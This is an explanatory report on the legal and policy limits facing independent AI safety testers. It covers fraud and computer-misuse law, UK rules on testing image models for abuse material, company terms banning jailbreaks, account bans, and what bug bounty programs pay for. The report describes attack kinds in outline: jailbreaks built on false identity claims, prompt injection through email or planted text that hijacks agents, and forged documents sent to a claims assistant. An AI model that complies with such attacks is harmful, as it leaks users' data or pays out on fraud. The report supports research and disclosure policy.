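Madelyne Xiao, Andrew Sellars and Sarah Scheffler found anti-fraud laws a greater difficulty than the CFAA when planning a study of online age checks, as they explain in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*. They wanted participants to put on simple disguises and present various ID cards, to see whether the software would misjudge their ages. With help from a legal clinic, they designed the study to comply with the CFAA by avoiding unauthorized access to any system. But the study would still involve giving false information to the age checkers, some of it on government-issued ID.

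The federal wire fraud statute is the broadest of these laws. It sets a penalty of up to 20 years in prison for using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property through false statements. Other federal and state laws cover identity fraud. Using a fake or altered ID can be a crime in itself, depending on the jurisdiction and how the ID was altered.

Xiao and her co-authors define deception broadly. It includes a false or misleading statement about the researcher's identity, motives or methods, made to a person or a computer to gain information or access, or to see how the target responds. By that definition, a jailbreak that begins with a false claim like "I'm a nurse" is deceptive. But it would be a weak basis for a wire fraud case, because the tester gets only a few paragraphs of text and nobody loses money.

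The risk is greater when the system gives out something of value. If a tester sends the insurer's claims assistant a forged repair invoice and it pays her, she has obtained money through a false statement. She could argue that she had no intent to defraud because she always meant to return the money. A 2006 book on phishing research argued similarly that researchers don't defraud their subjects because they don't intend to benefit, but Xiao and her co-authors think the legal question is harder than that.

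The protections researchers have won under one law don't carry over to others. The Justice Department's 2022 policy, for example, applies only to charges under the CFAA, so a prosecutor could charge a researcher with fraud without departing from it. Xiao and her co-authors point out that governments may have a motive to prosecute researchers who study the government's own online services or political disinformation.

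A company can remove much of this risk by agreeing to the test in advance, since it then knows that some of its applicants or customers may be fake. But a company that knows about a discrimination audit can also prepare for it, so auditors often prefer not to ask permission.

### Tests that would produce illegal images

Testing whether an AI model will produce child sexual abuse material can itself create illegal output. Creating, possessing or distributing such images is a crime in the UK even if AI generated them, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). If a tester asks an image model for one and it refuses, she learns only that a single prompt didn't work, but if the safeguard fails, she has made an illegal image. The same is true if she runs a downloaded model on her own computer, because the offense doesn't depend on whose computer she uses.

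In November 2025 the British government acknowledged that this was preventing safety work. Its *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* explained that the law either barred companies from testing whether their models could produce abuse images, extreme pornography or intimate images made without the subject's consent, or exposed them to significant legal risk if they tried. Developers therefore couldn't tell when their safeguards failed or check that a fix had worked.

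The government's solution was a testing defense, which Parliament included in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Ministers first make regulations, which Parliament must approve. They can then authorize particular people or organizations, without a parliamentary vote on each one, to test whether a technology can create the prohibited material. Those testers have a defense to the relevant offenses. According to the memorandum, ministers can attach conditions to an authorization, charge fees for it and withdraw it. The regulations may also make breaching the conditions a crime punishable by a fine, which the government thinks may be necessary because the material is sensitive and the underlying offenses are serious.

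The government originally planned to cover only tools for generating child abuse images. It later extended the defense to the other kinds of image and to text such as advice on grooming techniques, according to *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025). Ministers will be able to choose AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. They wanted to act because reports of AI-generated abuse material rose from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025, according to the foundation's figures.

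The Act also makes it an offense, punishable by up to five years in prison, to possess, adapt or supply an AI model optimized to make child abuse images. Researchers who want to study how offenders modify ordinary models will need the testing defense for this offense too.

The Act became law on April 29, 2026, but it authorizes nobody by itself, because the defense depends on the regulations. Only some of the Act's provisions came into force on June 29, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Once fully in effect, the defense will protect only testers the government has chosen. An academic who suspects a company's safeguards are weak will have to apply for authorization or leave the work to someone who has it.

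US federal law also bans possessing child abuse images, including computer-generated ones that look like photographs of real children. Someone charged with possession has a defense if she had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement. This defense might protect a person who came across an image by accident, but it would be of little use to a tester who needs hundreds of outputs to estimate how often a safeguard fails.

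Without authorization, testers can collect only indirect evidence. For example, they can check whether a model will make legal sexual images of adults, or search its training data for known abuse images. These checks can reveal warning signs but can't prove that the safeguard works.

### Anti-hacking law in Britain and the rest of Europe

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 prohibits all unauthorized access to computer material regardless of motive, according to NCC Group, a security firm that campaigns to change the law. British testers can't rely on *Van Buren*, the US Supreme Court ruling that narrowly interpreted what it means to exceed authorized access.

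In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defense for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Security Minister* (2025). In May 2026, the government announced that the reform would be part of its National Security Bill.

The plans are much narrower than campaigners had hoped. *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, an article in The Record, reports details from people briefed on them. The defense would cover only scanning of internet-connected systems, and a researcher would have to stop as soon as she found a vulnerability, before confirming that it was real. She would have to be a British national with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council, which only about 300 people hold. She would also have to do the work herself, but the plans didn't specify whether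 that rules out using an AI agent. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal.

On those terms, the defense would give AI testers almost no protection. Sending prompts to a chatbot isn't scanning, so the defense wouldn't cover it. And a researcher who had to stop at the first sign of a flaw couldn't show that a prompt injection in an email actually reaches the payment service, which is what the system's owner would most need to know.

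Industry groups told The Record that Germany, France, the Netherlands and Belgium have less restrictive laws and haven't reported any difficulty prosecuting criminals as a result. Belgium has gone furthest in writing protection into law. Since 2023 it has allowed people to look for vulnerabilities without the owner's permission if they do no more than necessary and promptly report what they find to the owner and the national cybersecurity center. They also need the center's consent to publish. In December 2025, Portugal added an exemption to its cybercrime law, whose conditions include immediate reporting and a ban on methods such as phishing and overloading a service. Germany's justice ministry drafted an exemption in 2024, but the governing coalition collapsed before parliament could pass it.

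The Belgian and Portuguese laws cover vulnerabilities in computer systems. A prompt injection that exposes a customer's files would probably count as one, but a chatbot's tendency to give women worse financial advice probably wouldn't. Someone who tests for bias through her own account is more likely to need protection from a fraud claim or an account ban, and these laws protect against neither.

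### The most exposed tests

| Test | Main legal risk | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking a chatbot through one's own account | Breach of the terms of service | Copyright Office's view that Section 1201 doesn't apply |
| Decrypting a model on a device to check for bias | Section 1201 | The copyright owner's permission |
| Reading another customer's files | Anti-hacking law | US charging policy; Belgian and Portuguese exemptions |
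| Sending forged documents to a system that pays claims | Fraud law | The paying company's advance consent |
| Testing whether a model produces child abuse images | Criminal law on possessing and making them | In the UK, authorization from a minister |

Tests for child abuse images carry the most legal risk. In the other rows, permission from the right company removes most of the risk, but no company can authorize someone to make an illegal image. The developer's own staff face the same restriction, so the company can't do this testing internally either. Until a government authorizes testers, people will probably discover a failure in the safeguards against these images only after an offender has exploited it.

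Using forged documents and false identities carries the next-highest legal risk, because the potential penalties are severe and the exceptions for security research don't cover fraud. A researcher can reduce the risk by using a test account that can't pay out real money, though she then learns less about the live system. Text jailbreaks carry the least risk, although they have attracted much of the legal debate. A researcher who uses only her own account has more to fear from the company's terms of service than from any of these statutes.

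## Terms of service, account bans and what researchers say they avoid

Breaking a chatbot's terms of service is usually a breach of contract rather than a crime, but it gives the company grounds to close the tester's account. Anyone can read what the terms prohibit, but it is harder to find out how much research they prevent, because most of the evidence is what researchers say about their own choices.

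### What the companies prohibit

Rules against bypassing safeguards affect red teamers most. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires the company's authorization for "jailbreaking or prompt injection". Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) contain a similar ban, except for Google's own "safety and bug testing programs". The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, exempts only members of an "official Red Team" and people with the company's written consent. An older version, xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, required only the company's "official blessing".

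OpenAI's wording is the broadest. Its *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", in the same list as terrorism and weapons development. OpenAI doesn't define unsolicited safety testing, which could mean testing OpenAI's models without an invitation or using them to test someone else's system. The policies permit "model evaluation and benchmarking", but in a passage about training competing models, so a red teamer probably couldn't cite that permission to justify a jailbreak.

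Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026) don't mention jailbreaking, but Midjourney prohibits adult content and gore, so someone testing its filters breaks the rules whenever a filter lets either through. Midjourney can also ban anyone "at any time, and for any reason".

Most of these companies can give a researcher permission, but behaving responsibly does not by itself exempt her. Google comes closest to a general exception. Under its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), Google "may make exceptions" on scientific or educational grounds, but the policy gives no procedure for requesting one. It is also unclear whether a researcher who jailbreaks a model without an invitation counts as part of Google's testing programs, since its AI bounty excludes jailbreaks.

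Rules on automated queries affect anyone looking for rare failures. If a safeguard fails once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one failure. At one prompt a minute, that would take 50 hours, so she would normally write a script. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT, prohibit extracting output automatically. She can run her script through OpenAI's API, the interface that developers' programs use, but OpenAI's *Services Agreement* forbids bypassing safety measures there. The API may also lack ChatGPT's filters and settings, so a large test of the API can miss flaws in the product most people use. Midjourney bans automated tools completely.

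OpenAI, SpaceXSI and Midjourney also ban reverse engineering, which means using a system's behavior to work out how it is built. Google bans it only when the aim is to extract trade secrets or other proprietary information. OpenAI separately prohibits bypassing safeguards to extract its models' "protected reasoning". This rule could obstruct research into whether the reasons a model gives users match its hidden reasoning.

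The terms restrict publication less than testing. Those of OpenAI, Google and Midjourney do not ban publishing test results outright, though ChatGPT users must also follow OpenAI's separate publication policy. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) requires users to get permission to use the outputs of its chatbot, Grok, and to credit the service. Taken literally, this clause would require a researcher to get SpaceXSI's approval to quote an embarrassing answer. But the clause refers to the company's brand guidelines, so its lawyers may have been thinking of advertising.

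Anthropic prohibits using its products to get around the guardrails or terms of other services. A researcher who has Claude write jailbreaks for a rival's chatbot could therefore lose her Claude account for breaking the rival's rules.

Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. They concluded that research on breaching guardrails "would be prohibited". This holds for most uninvited work but is too broad for the current terms, under which Anthropic, Google and SpaceXSI allow such research with permission. They also identified problems for research that involves no jailbreak. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek restrict passing a chatbot off as a person, which could rule out an experiment on whether people can tell the difference.

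### From warning to ban

Companies look for violations mainly with software. According to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), OpenAI uses classifiers (models trained to flag certain content), reasoning models and blocklists. It also responds to user reports, and its staff may review what the software flags. The penalty depends partly on how serious the violation is and whether the user has done it before.

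This puts careful researchers at a disadvantage. They repeat an attack many times with small variations to get reliable results, and a classifier may be unable to tell them from persistent abusers.

AI companies often warn users before banning them. According to OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?*, the company may warn a user who tries to get around its filters, and may permanently deactivate the account if the user continues. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on violations across the whole account, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeal*. If a university lab shares one account, a student's jailbreak experiments could count against everyone in the lab.

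Google warns on a help page about its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that repeated violations may lead to restrictions on a person's Google account as well as on their use of Google's AI tools. Many people could then lose access to their email and documents.

The companies differ in what they promise a user whose account they close.

| Company | Notice and reasons | Appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Advance notice and a reason when reasonably possible, with exceptions such as ongoing investigations | Yes |
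| OpenAI | May explain its decision | Yes |
| Anthropic | May warn the user first | Yes, by logging in to the banned account |
| SpaceXSI | No notice required | Yes, by email |
| Midjourney | None promised | None in its terms |

Midjourney can treat banned users better than its terms require. In *Blocked from Midjourney due to accessing our services via automation*, a user posted a ban notice that gave a reason and linked to an appeal form. Meta can suspend or limit access to its Llama API without notice, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. But Meta has also released Llama models for download, so losing API access wouldn't stop all testing.

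An appeal may come too late for a study. Anthropic warns that its replies are taking longer than normal. If a researcher regains her account after two months, the company may have already replaced the model she was testing.

### Why losing an account can deter more than a lawsuit

A lawsuit could hurt a researcher far more than a ban, but a ban is much more likely. A company can ban an account within minutes, without convincing a judge or showing that the test caused any harm, and few people outside the company will hear about it.

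A ban may disrupt a researcher's other projects as well as the experiment that led to it, since she may use the same model to write code or analyze data. She also can't check whether the company has fixed the flaw she reported. A doctoral student whose thesis depends on one company's model has good reason to avoid an experiment that could get her banned, even if she thinks the company would never sue.

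A banned researcher who opens a new account breaches the terms of service again, and this could strengthen a claim of unauthorized access under US anti-hacking law. Anthropic prohibits using another account to get around a ban, SpaceXSI excludes anyone it has previously removed, and Midjourney allows each user only one account.

### What researchers reported in 2024

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues described how these rules were affecting research and compared policies for the leading systems of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their policies. The researchers found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

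Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) also found little transparency in an earlier count. In 2023, only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification. Several people worked on both comparisons, so they aren't independent evidence.

Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney suspended the most. Longpre's team withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't tell how many suspensions there were or whether the companies had good reasons.

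They describe one case openly, that of Reid Southen, an artist who worked with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus to test whether Midjourney would produce copyrighted images. Midjourney banned his accounts without warning or explanation and didn't refund his subscriptions. Losing subscription fees this way can quickly cost a banned user hundreds of dollars. Midjourney also made it harder to open new accounts by blocking credit cards and email addresses.

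Southen told Xfire (*Midjourney criticized on social media after concerns were raised about potential infringement*) that other people had posted similar images and that Midjourney banned him for criticizing it. Nobody has proved that motive, and Southen co-wrote the 2024 paper with 22 others, so he isn't an independent witness. The bans didn't keep his findings from the public, but a researcher with a single university account might have had to stop.

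The paper also draws on informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues. Many researchers waited to see what happened to the first people who tested a system, then kept to similar methods. This delays research and leaves many testers trying the same attacks.

Companies gave little guidance on publishing findings, so some researchers shared theirs only with close contacts or released them late. The company may still learn about the flaw, but other researchers can't check the result or look for the same flaw elsewhere.

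Researchers also had an incentive to study safer problems. They might choose mild attacks over dangerous ones, or test a model's text rather than its images or its use of tools. The number of published studies could therefore grow while few of them cover the flaws that are most likely to get a researcher banned for studying them.

### How far to trust that testimony

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is skewed toward people who chose to do safety research. It leaves out people who were too worried to start, so it may understate the problem. Longpre and colleagues could also have overstated the problem, because they were campaigning for legal protections. They didn't count how many researchers had changed their plans.

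They also say that OpenAI's enforcement was "often lax", although many researchers were hesitant about testing its models. This weakens the idea that strict terms stop most research. The terms could still deter researchers, because a researcher can't know in advance whether the company will enforce them against her.

Research at the time was concentrated on OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama models. Fear of bans might explain some of the work on Llama, which people could run on their own computers. But researchers also studied OpenAI's models despite the risk of a ban, because the models performed well, had many users and were available through an API. Researchers' choice of models therefore can't show how much research bans deter.

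One team's experience with Baidu's Ernie is better evidence, because account suspensions led the team to leave the model out of its main experiment. But the team had already started testing Ernie, so its experience doesn't show how many people never try.

Social media research offers a rough comparison. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 Ars Technica report that more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X because they feared Elon Musk might sue them. The 2024 discussions about AI didn't provide a similar count, though the X figure still relies on researchers' own explanations. Davidson and colleagues describe social platforms that began charging researchers for data or removed their access, so some of the work on X might have ended even without the fear of lawsuits.

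Davidson and colleagues studied documents rather than researchers, and recommend interviews to check their conclusions. Interviews would be most useful if they included researchers who had moved to other subjects. Researchers could also compare how often different teams test a model before and after its developer changes the rules. If uninvited testing of that company's models fell but testing of its competitors' models did not, this would be stronger evidence that the rules had an effect than anyone's recollection.

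### What has changed since 2024

Google and Anthropic now let banned users appeal, an option Longpre and colleagues didn't find at either company in 2024. OpenAI added its appeals process in November 2023. The same update prohibited getting around OpenAI's security measures (Bai, 2023, *OpenAI tightens security and adds appeal mechanism for suspended accounts*).

Midjourney has removed from its terms a threat to "come find You and collect that money" from users whose copyright violations cost it money. But the old terms mentioned legal action only in such cases, according to Open Terms Archive's *Midjourney strengthens policies on intellectual property infringements*. Midjourney now reserves the right to take legal action or impose a permanent ban whether or not the infringement cost it money.

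Some rules on testing have become stricter. xAI replaced its "blessing" with written consent, and OpenAI has prohibited unsolicited safety testing since at least October 2025, the date on an archived copy of its *Usage policies*. Google loosened its rules by adding possible exceptions, which *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes as covering certain academic and journalistic uses. A researcher who loses her account today has a better chance of getting it back than in 2024, but she will find it harder to argue that the company allowed her test.

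### The companies' case

Companies need some of these rules to stop misuse. A criminal and a researcher can send the same request for malware, and if a company exempted everyone who claimed to be doing research, criminals would say the same. Anthropic tightened its rules on hacking in 2025 because of the potential for "scaled abuse, malware creation, and cyber attacks", according to Techedt's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns*.

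Automated use can also harm other customers. In March 2024 Midjourney blamed an outage on someone at Stability AI, a competitor. It said the person was trying to collect prompts and images in bulk, and it banned all of Stability AI's employees indefinitely, according to The Verge Today's *Midjourney bans Stability AI employees data theft outage*. Midjourney also announced that it would ban the employees of any other company that used "aggressive automation". The outage is a good reason to limit scripts, but under a policy like this, a whole organization could lose access because of one tester's mistake.

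OpenAI argues that using its outputs to train competing models should be restricted for safety, because a model trained this way could gain dangerous abilities without the safeguards of the original. The restriction also protects OpenAI from competitors, but that doesn't make the safety argument wrong.

The weakness in the companies' case is that people who intend harm can ignore the terms and open another account when caught. Researchers are more likely to obey, so the terms can deter people who look for flaws without stopping those who exploit them. In January 2026, Davidson and colleagues reported that users had generated at least 20,000 sexualized images of women and children with Grok since December 25. xAI had said it would suspend users for this, but the abuse continued. Users, rather than xAI's own monitoring, appear to have exposed the abuse.

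Still, a company that couldn't ban people for bypassing safeguards would have trouble removing even the abusers it caught. This justifies asking researchers to identify themselves and explain their tests, but not denying them a way to apply for an exception. OpenAI reserves its exceptions for "specific partners", and Midjourney's terms include no exception for research.

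## What bug bounty and disclosure policies accept

AI companies forbid certain tests in their terms of service and request certain reports in their bug bounty and disclosure policies. The best evidence on what they request is a study of 264 AI vendors by Piao and colleagues, the first systematic count of the kinds of AI flaw that such policies accept and refuse. They presented it in 2026 at USENIX Security, a leading academic conference, but their data end in August 2025, and some of the largest companies have changed their programs since then.

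### How the researchers counted

Piao and colleagues took vendors from nine AI categories in product lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm. The categories included coding assistants, chatbot platforms and data science tools, and the researchers grouped the products by company. They looked for policies on bounty platforms, in the standard files that websites use to publish security contacts, through search engines and on the companies' own sites. They found 168 documents, ranging from full bounty rules to little more than an email address.

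They then searched the documents for AI terms taken from security glossaries. Only 48 companies, or 18% of the sample, mentioned AI flaws. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and sorted them by topic. As a check, two of them independently sorted the same 100 passages. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Other readers would therefore probably sort the same policies in much the same way. The sample is a bigger limitation because it leaves out companies that merely put a chatbot on their website, such as the insurer with the claims assistant. The researchers' preliminary look at smaller vendors that use off-the-shelf AI suggested that few had addressed AI flaws in their policies. Among all companies with customer-facing AI, the share whose policies mention AI flaws is probably well below 18%.

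### Silence is more common than refusal

Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles.

| Profile | Vendors | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 (17%) | Explain how to report AI flaws, or which ones they accept |
| Silent | 115 (44%) | Take reports of flaws but don't mention AI |
| Restrictive | 103 (39%) | Have no reporting channel, or refuse reports about AI |

Only nine of the proactive vendors encouraged AI reports: Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic, Hugging Face, Priceline, Mozilla, Atlassian and Skyscanner. These companies usually defined the flaws they wanted reported and gave examples. Skyscanner, a travel search company, supplied a sample query for testing its AI for bias. Another 29 vendors, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, added AI products or flaws to their ordinary lists with little explanation. The other eight took AI reports through unpaid back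 channels.

The label "restrictive" overstates the third group's hostility. Of its 103 vendors, 96 had no channel that the researchers could find, and some of those may rely on their own staff or hired testers. The other seven refused AI reports. Tripadvisor declared attacks on its AI systems ineligible, while the Brazilian bank Nubank described its exclusion as temporary. The boundaries between the groups are also slightly imprecise, because the 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refused add up to 53, five more than the 48 the researchers counted as mentioning AI.

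Bug hunters may find it hardest to tell what a vendor will accept when its policy doesn't mention AI flaws. Of the 115 such vendors, 49 ran their programs on platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which have added AI flaws to the categories a hunter can select when submitting a report. A hunter can therefore submit a report under prompt injection without knowing whether the company will accept it.

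About 48% of companies that make models mentioned AI flaws, compared with 17% of companies that use models. Only 8% of model providers had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of data science platforms. The researchers suggest that those platforms may be harder for attackers to reach than a chatbot on the open internet, which would make the gap less worrying.

Legal protection followed the same pattern. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbor clause in 18% of traditional policies (those that don't mention AI) and in 67% of AI-specific ones. The gap probably exists because companies with detailed policies tend to include more of everything, rather than because mentioning AI leads them to add a safe harbor. The AI-specific policies were also about twice as likely to promise a response within a certain time. If the two percentages apply to 120 and 48 policies, about 54 vendors, or one in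 five of the whole sample, offered some protection. Many others only reminded researchers to obey the law. Three-quarters of the traditional policies with such a reminder named no particular law.

### Which flaws the policies accept

The researchers found 140 places where a policy put a type of AI flaw in or out of scope. Five types show the range.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Acceptance rate |
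|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction (copying a model, or learning its design, by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements that the model presents as fact) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These rates come from the paper's table of counts. The text has slightly different figures in places, such as 42% for harmful output and 17% for hallucination.

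Companies were most consistent about flaws defined by the security goal they violate, without naming an AI technique. Of 32 mentions of such flaws, 29 (91%) were in scope, including all nine of improper access to data and all eight of getting around authorization. A bug bounty hunter who gets a chatbot to show her a stranger's file would therefore do better to report it as access to another customer's data than as a jailbreak, even if she used a jailbreak to get it.

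Piao and colleagues found 33 bounties that covered some AI flaws and had public reward information. Twenty used the same reward scale for AI flaws as for other flaws. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most traditional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than for the most serious traditional flaw.

Vendors gave several reasons for excluding flaws. Eight said the flaw had no demonstrable impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five said testers couldn't reproduce the behavior consistently, and four considered the risk low. Two, including OpenAI, said they couldn't patch the flaw. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely might not be feasible.

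### How the exclusions could skew the record

Suppose AI products contain 100 flaws of each of the five types in the table, and hunters report every flaw that is in scope and no others. Companies would receive reports of about 247 of the 500 flaws: 90 on model extraction, 71 on prompt injection, 45 on harmful output, 27 on jailbreaks and 14 on hallucination. Each type makes up 20% of the flaws, but model extraction would make up 36% of the reports and hallucination only about 6%, so someone who saw only the reports would think model extraction was about six times as common as hallucination.

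The acceptance rates count policy mentions, so they don't measure what share of hallucinations goes unreported, or even what share of companies would reject a report. A startup's exclusion counts as much as Google's, although Google's covers far more users. The numbers are also so small that if one more company accepted hallucination reports, the rate would rise from one in seven (14%) to two in eight (25%).

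Mentions are also an unreliable sample of what companies think, because a company has most reason to write an exclusion when people keep sending it reports of that kind. Jailbreaks and hallucinations may look so unwelcome partly because amateurs find them easily, in which case a lack of reports isn't the problem. The illustration is therefore best read as a warning about bounty statistics, since a company's published list of the AI flaws hunters have found largely reflects what it agreed to pay for.

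### Policies compared with incidents and research

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with reports of real harm. They used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures submitted by journalists, users and researchers, and kept the 320 of 1,130 entries that involved vendors in their study. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of these 320 incidents and misinformation for 15%. Only 5% of vendors accepted reports about these content safety problems, which together made up 41% of the incidents.

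The researchers say that most incidents concern content safety, but by their own figures it was the largest group and not a majority. System failures and limitations made up another 25% of incidents, and privacy breaches 11%, which the policies cover rather better.

The comparison with research covered 260 papers on AI security and safety from four security conferences between 2020 and 2024. More than half dealt with attacks on the model itself, such as stealing it, corrupting its training data or feeding it inputs designed to cause errors. Academics and bounty programs were therefore interested in similar technical flaws, while the public record of harm contained a lot of bigoted and false output.

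Both comparisons tend to exaggerate how far companies and researchers are looking in the wrong place. The incident database depends heavily on news coverage, so it is more likely to include a chatbot that insults a minority than a data leak that a company quietly fixes. The papers came from computer security conferences, where one would expect technical attacks, and researchers who study bias usually publish elsewhere. The authors acknowledge both problems.

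An incident also doesn't always involve a flaw that a bounty hunter could have found. When somebody uses an image generator to make a fake photograph of a politician, the product may have worked as designed, and paying hunters to report that it can make realistic fakes would tell the company nothing new. But if a hiring tool ranks women below equally qualified men, an outside test could reveal this before anyone loses out on a job, and the company could correct it.

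The mismatch shows that the flaws companies pay for are a poor guide to the harms people report. Companies may still look for the other flaws internally or through private bounties, which the count left out.

The timing comparison has a similar weakness. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but Google and Microsoft were the first vendors to state that they accepted such reports, in 2023. This seven-year gap may overstate the delay, because a company could have paid for a report of model theft under its general rules at any time without using the academic term. Policies on prompt injection changed faster. Asana, which makes project management software, accepted reports of it as early as 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

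### What the largest programs accept now

Five large AI companies now have public rules that draw the line in similar places.

| Company | Accepted for payment | Unpaid in the public program | Where unpaid reports go |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hijacking another user's agent; evading account controls | General jailbreaks | Other reporting channels |
| Anthropic | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | An email address |
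| Google | Changing a victim's account or stealing data | Jailbreaks and alignment issues | Feedback tools in the product |
| Microsoft | Flaws with a security impact on other users | Harmful, false or biased content | A category in its reporting portal |
| Meta | Privacy and security flaws in its language models | Other problems with the models | Separate feedback channels |

OpenAI has gone furthest in paying for problems that aren't conventional security flaws. Its Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, covers attacks in which planted text takes over a victim's AI agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. It also covers agents taking prohibited actions on OpenAI's own website at scale, and model outputs that reveal proprietary information about reasoning. OpenAI's usage policies, however, prohibit bypassing safeguards to extract protected reasoning, so a bounty hunter would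 want to read both documents before starting.

OpenAI excludes general jailbreaks, such as making a model use rude language or repeat information that anyone could find with a search engine. It may still pay for a flaw outside its categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and OpenAI can take specific steps to fix it. A single broken filter could qualify, but a tendency to give worse medical advice in Swahili than in English probably couldn't, since no single step would remove it. Researchers can also apply to join OpenAI's private campaigns, such as those on biological risks.

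OpenAI requires that attacks on agents produce the behavior at least 50% of the time. The rule spares its staff from investigating an event that happened once, but it is very strict for a system that many people use. Suppose a malicious email takes over an agent on 5% of attempts. An attacker who sends it to 1,000 people whose agents read their mail will succeed about 50 times, yet the flaw won't qualify. OpenAI could instead ask for the number of successes in 200 attempts, which its staff could also check, though at greater expense.

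In May 2026, Anthropic closed its separate vulnerability disclosure program and directed all reports to its public bug bounty (Anthropic, 2026). The merger changed little for people who test the model's behavior. The old policy excluded "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" along with content issues. The current rules limit the bounty to flaws in Anthropic's infrastructure and code, and exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Under both versions, Anthropic invites researchers to email jailbreaks with enough detail to reproduce them, but offers no payment.

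Anthropic has offered better terms to researchers it invites. In August 2024, it offered them up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across many subjects, against an unreleased safety system. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no tech company at the time had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs, although Anthropic said it had already been rewarding an invited group. The following year, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* raised the maximum to $25,000 for an attack on another unreleased safeguard.

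Google has made roughly the same distinction since 2023. Under its 2023 rules, it accepted a prompt injection that a victim couldn't see and that changed the victim's account, but not a jailbreak in the user's own session. It also excluded outputs that appeared to copy protected works, so Reid Southen would have earned nothing for his discoveries about Midjourney if he had made them with a Google image generator.

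Google opened a dedicated AI bug bounty program in October 2025, with rewards of up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in its main products. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injection, jailbreaks and alignment issues as exclusions, but Google still pays when an attack results in stolen data or an altered account. The program paid out $350,000 in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*. Google also invites selected hackers to live events. One on AI in Tokyo led to more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

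Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* typically pays no reward for reports of harmful content, though Microsoft may still investigate them. In its classification of AI flaws, Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if it steals another user's data without the user clicking anything. It marks content problems, which include unfair treatment of demographic groups and encouragement of self-harm, only as in or out of scope for investigation and gives them no severity rating. Testers can submit these problems through the same portal as security flaws by choosing "AI derived harm", but the portal doesn't accept reports of child abuse material, which must go through other channels.

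Meta's rules are the shortest. Meta is interested in "integral privacy or security issues" with its language models, such as extracting training data, and directs other feedback elsewhere.

All five companies pay mainly for flaws that let an attacker harm another user or the company itself. For the insurer's claims assistant, such a rule would cover a forged invoice that makes the assistant reveal a stranger's medical records, but not the assistant wrongly telling a customer that her policy excludes flood damage, because no attacker is involved. Jailbreaks also fit the rule badly, because the people at risk from instructions for a weapon are usually not users of the chatbot. The private campaigns cover some jailbreaks, on the few subjects that worry the companies most.

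### Whether the exclusions make sense

Companies have to read the reports people send them. In 2024 Meta received nearly 10,000 reports across all its products and paid for nearly 600, according to its *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025). If each of the roughly 9,400 others took half an hour to assess, Meta spent about 4,700 hours on them, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. AI has made reports easier to write. GitHub split its bounty into public and private schemes in July 2026 after a flood of AI-generated submissions, according to Hale's *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (2026). A program that paid for every jailbreak would be especially easy to flood, because a hunter can reword one successful prompt in hundreds of ways.

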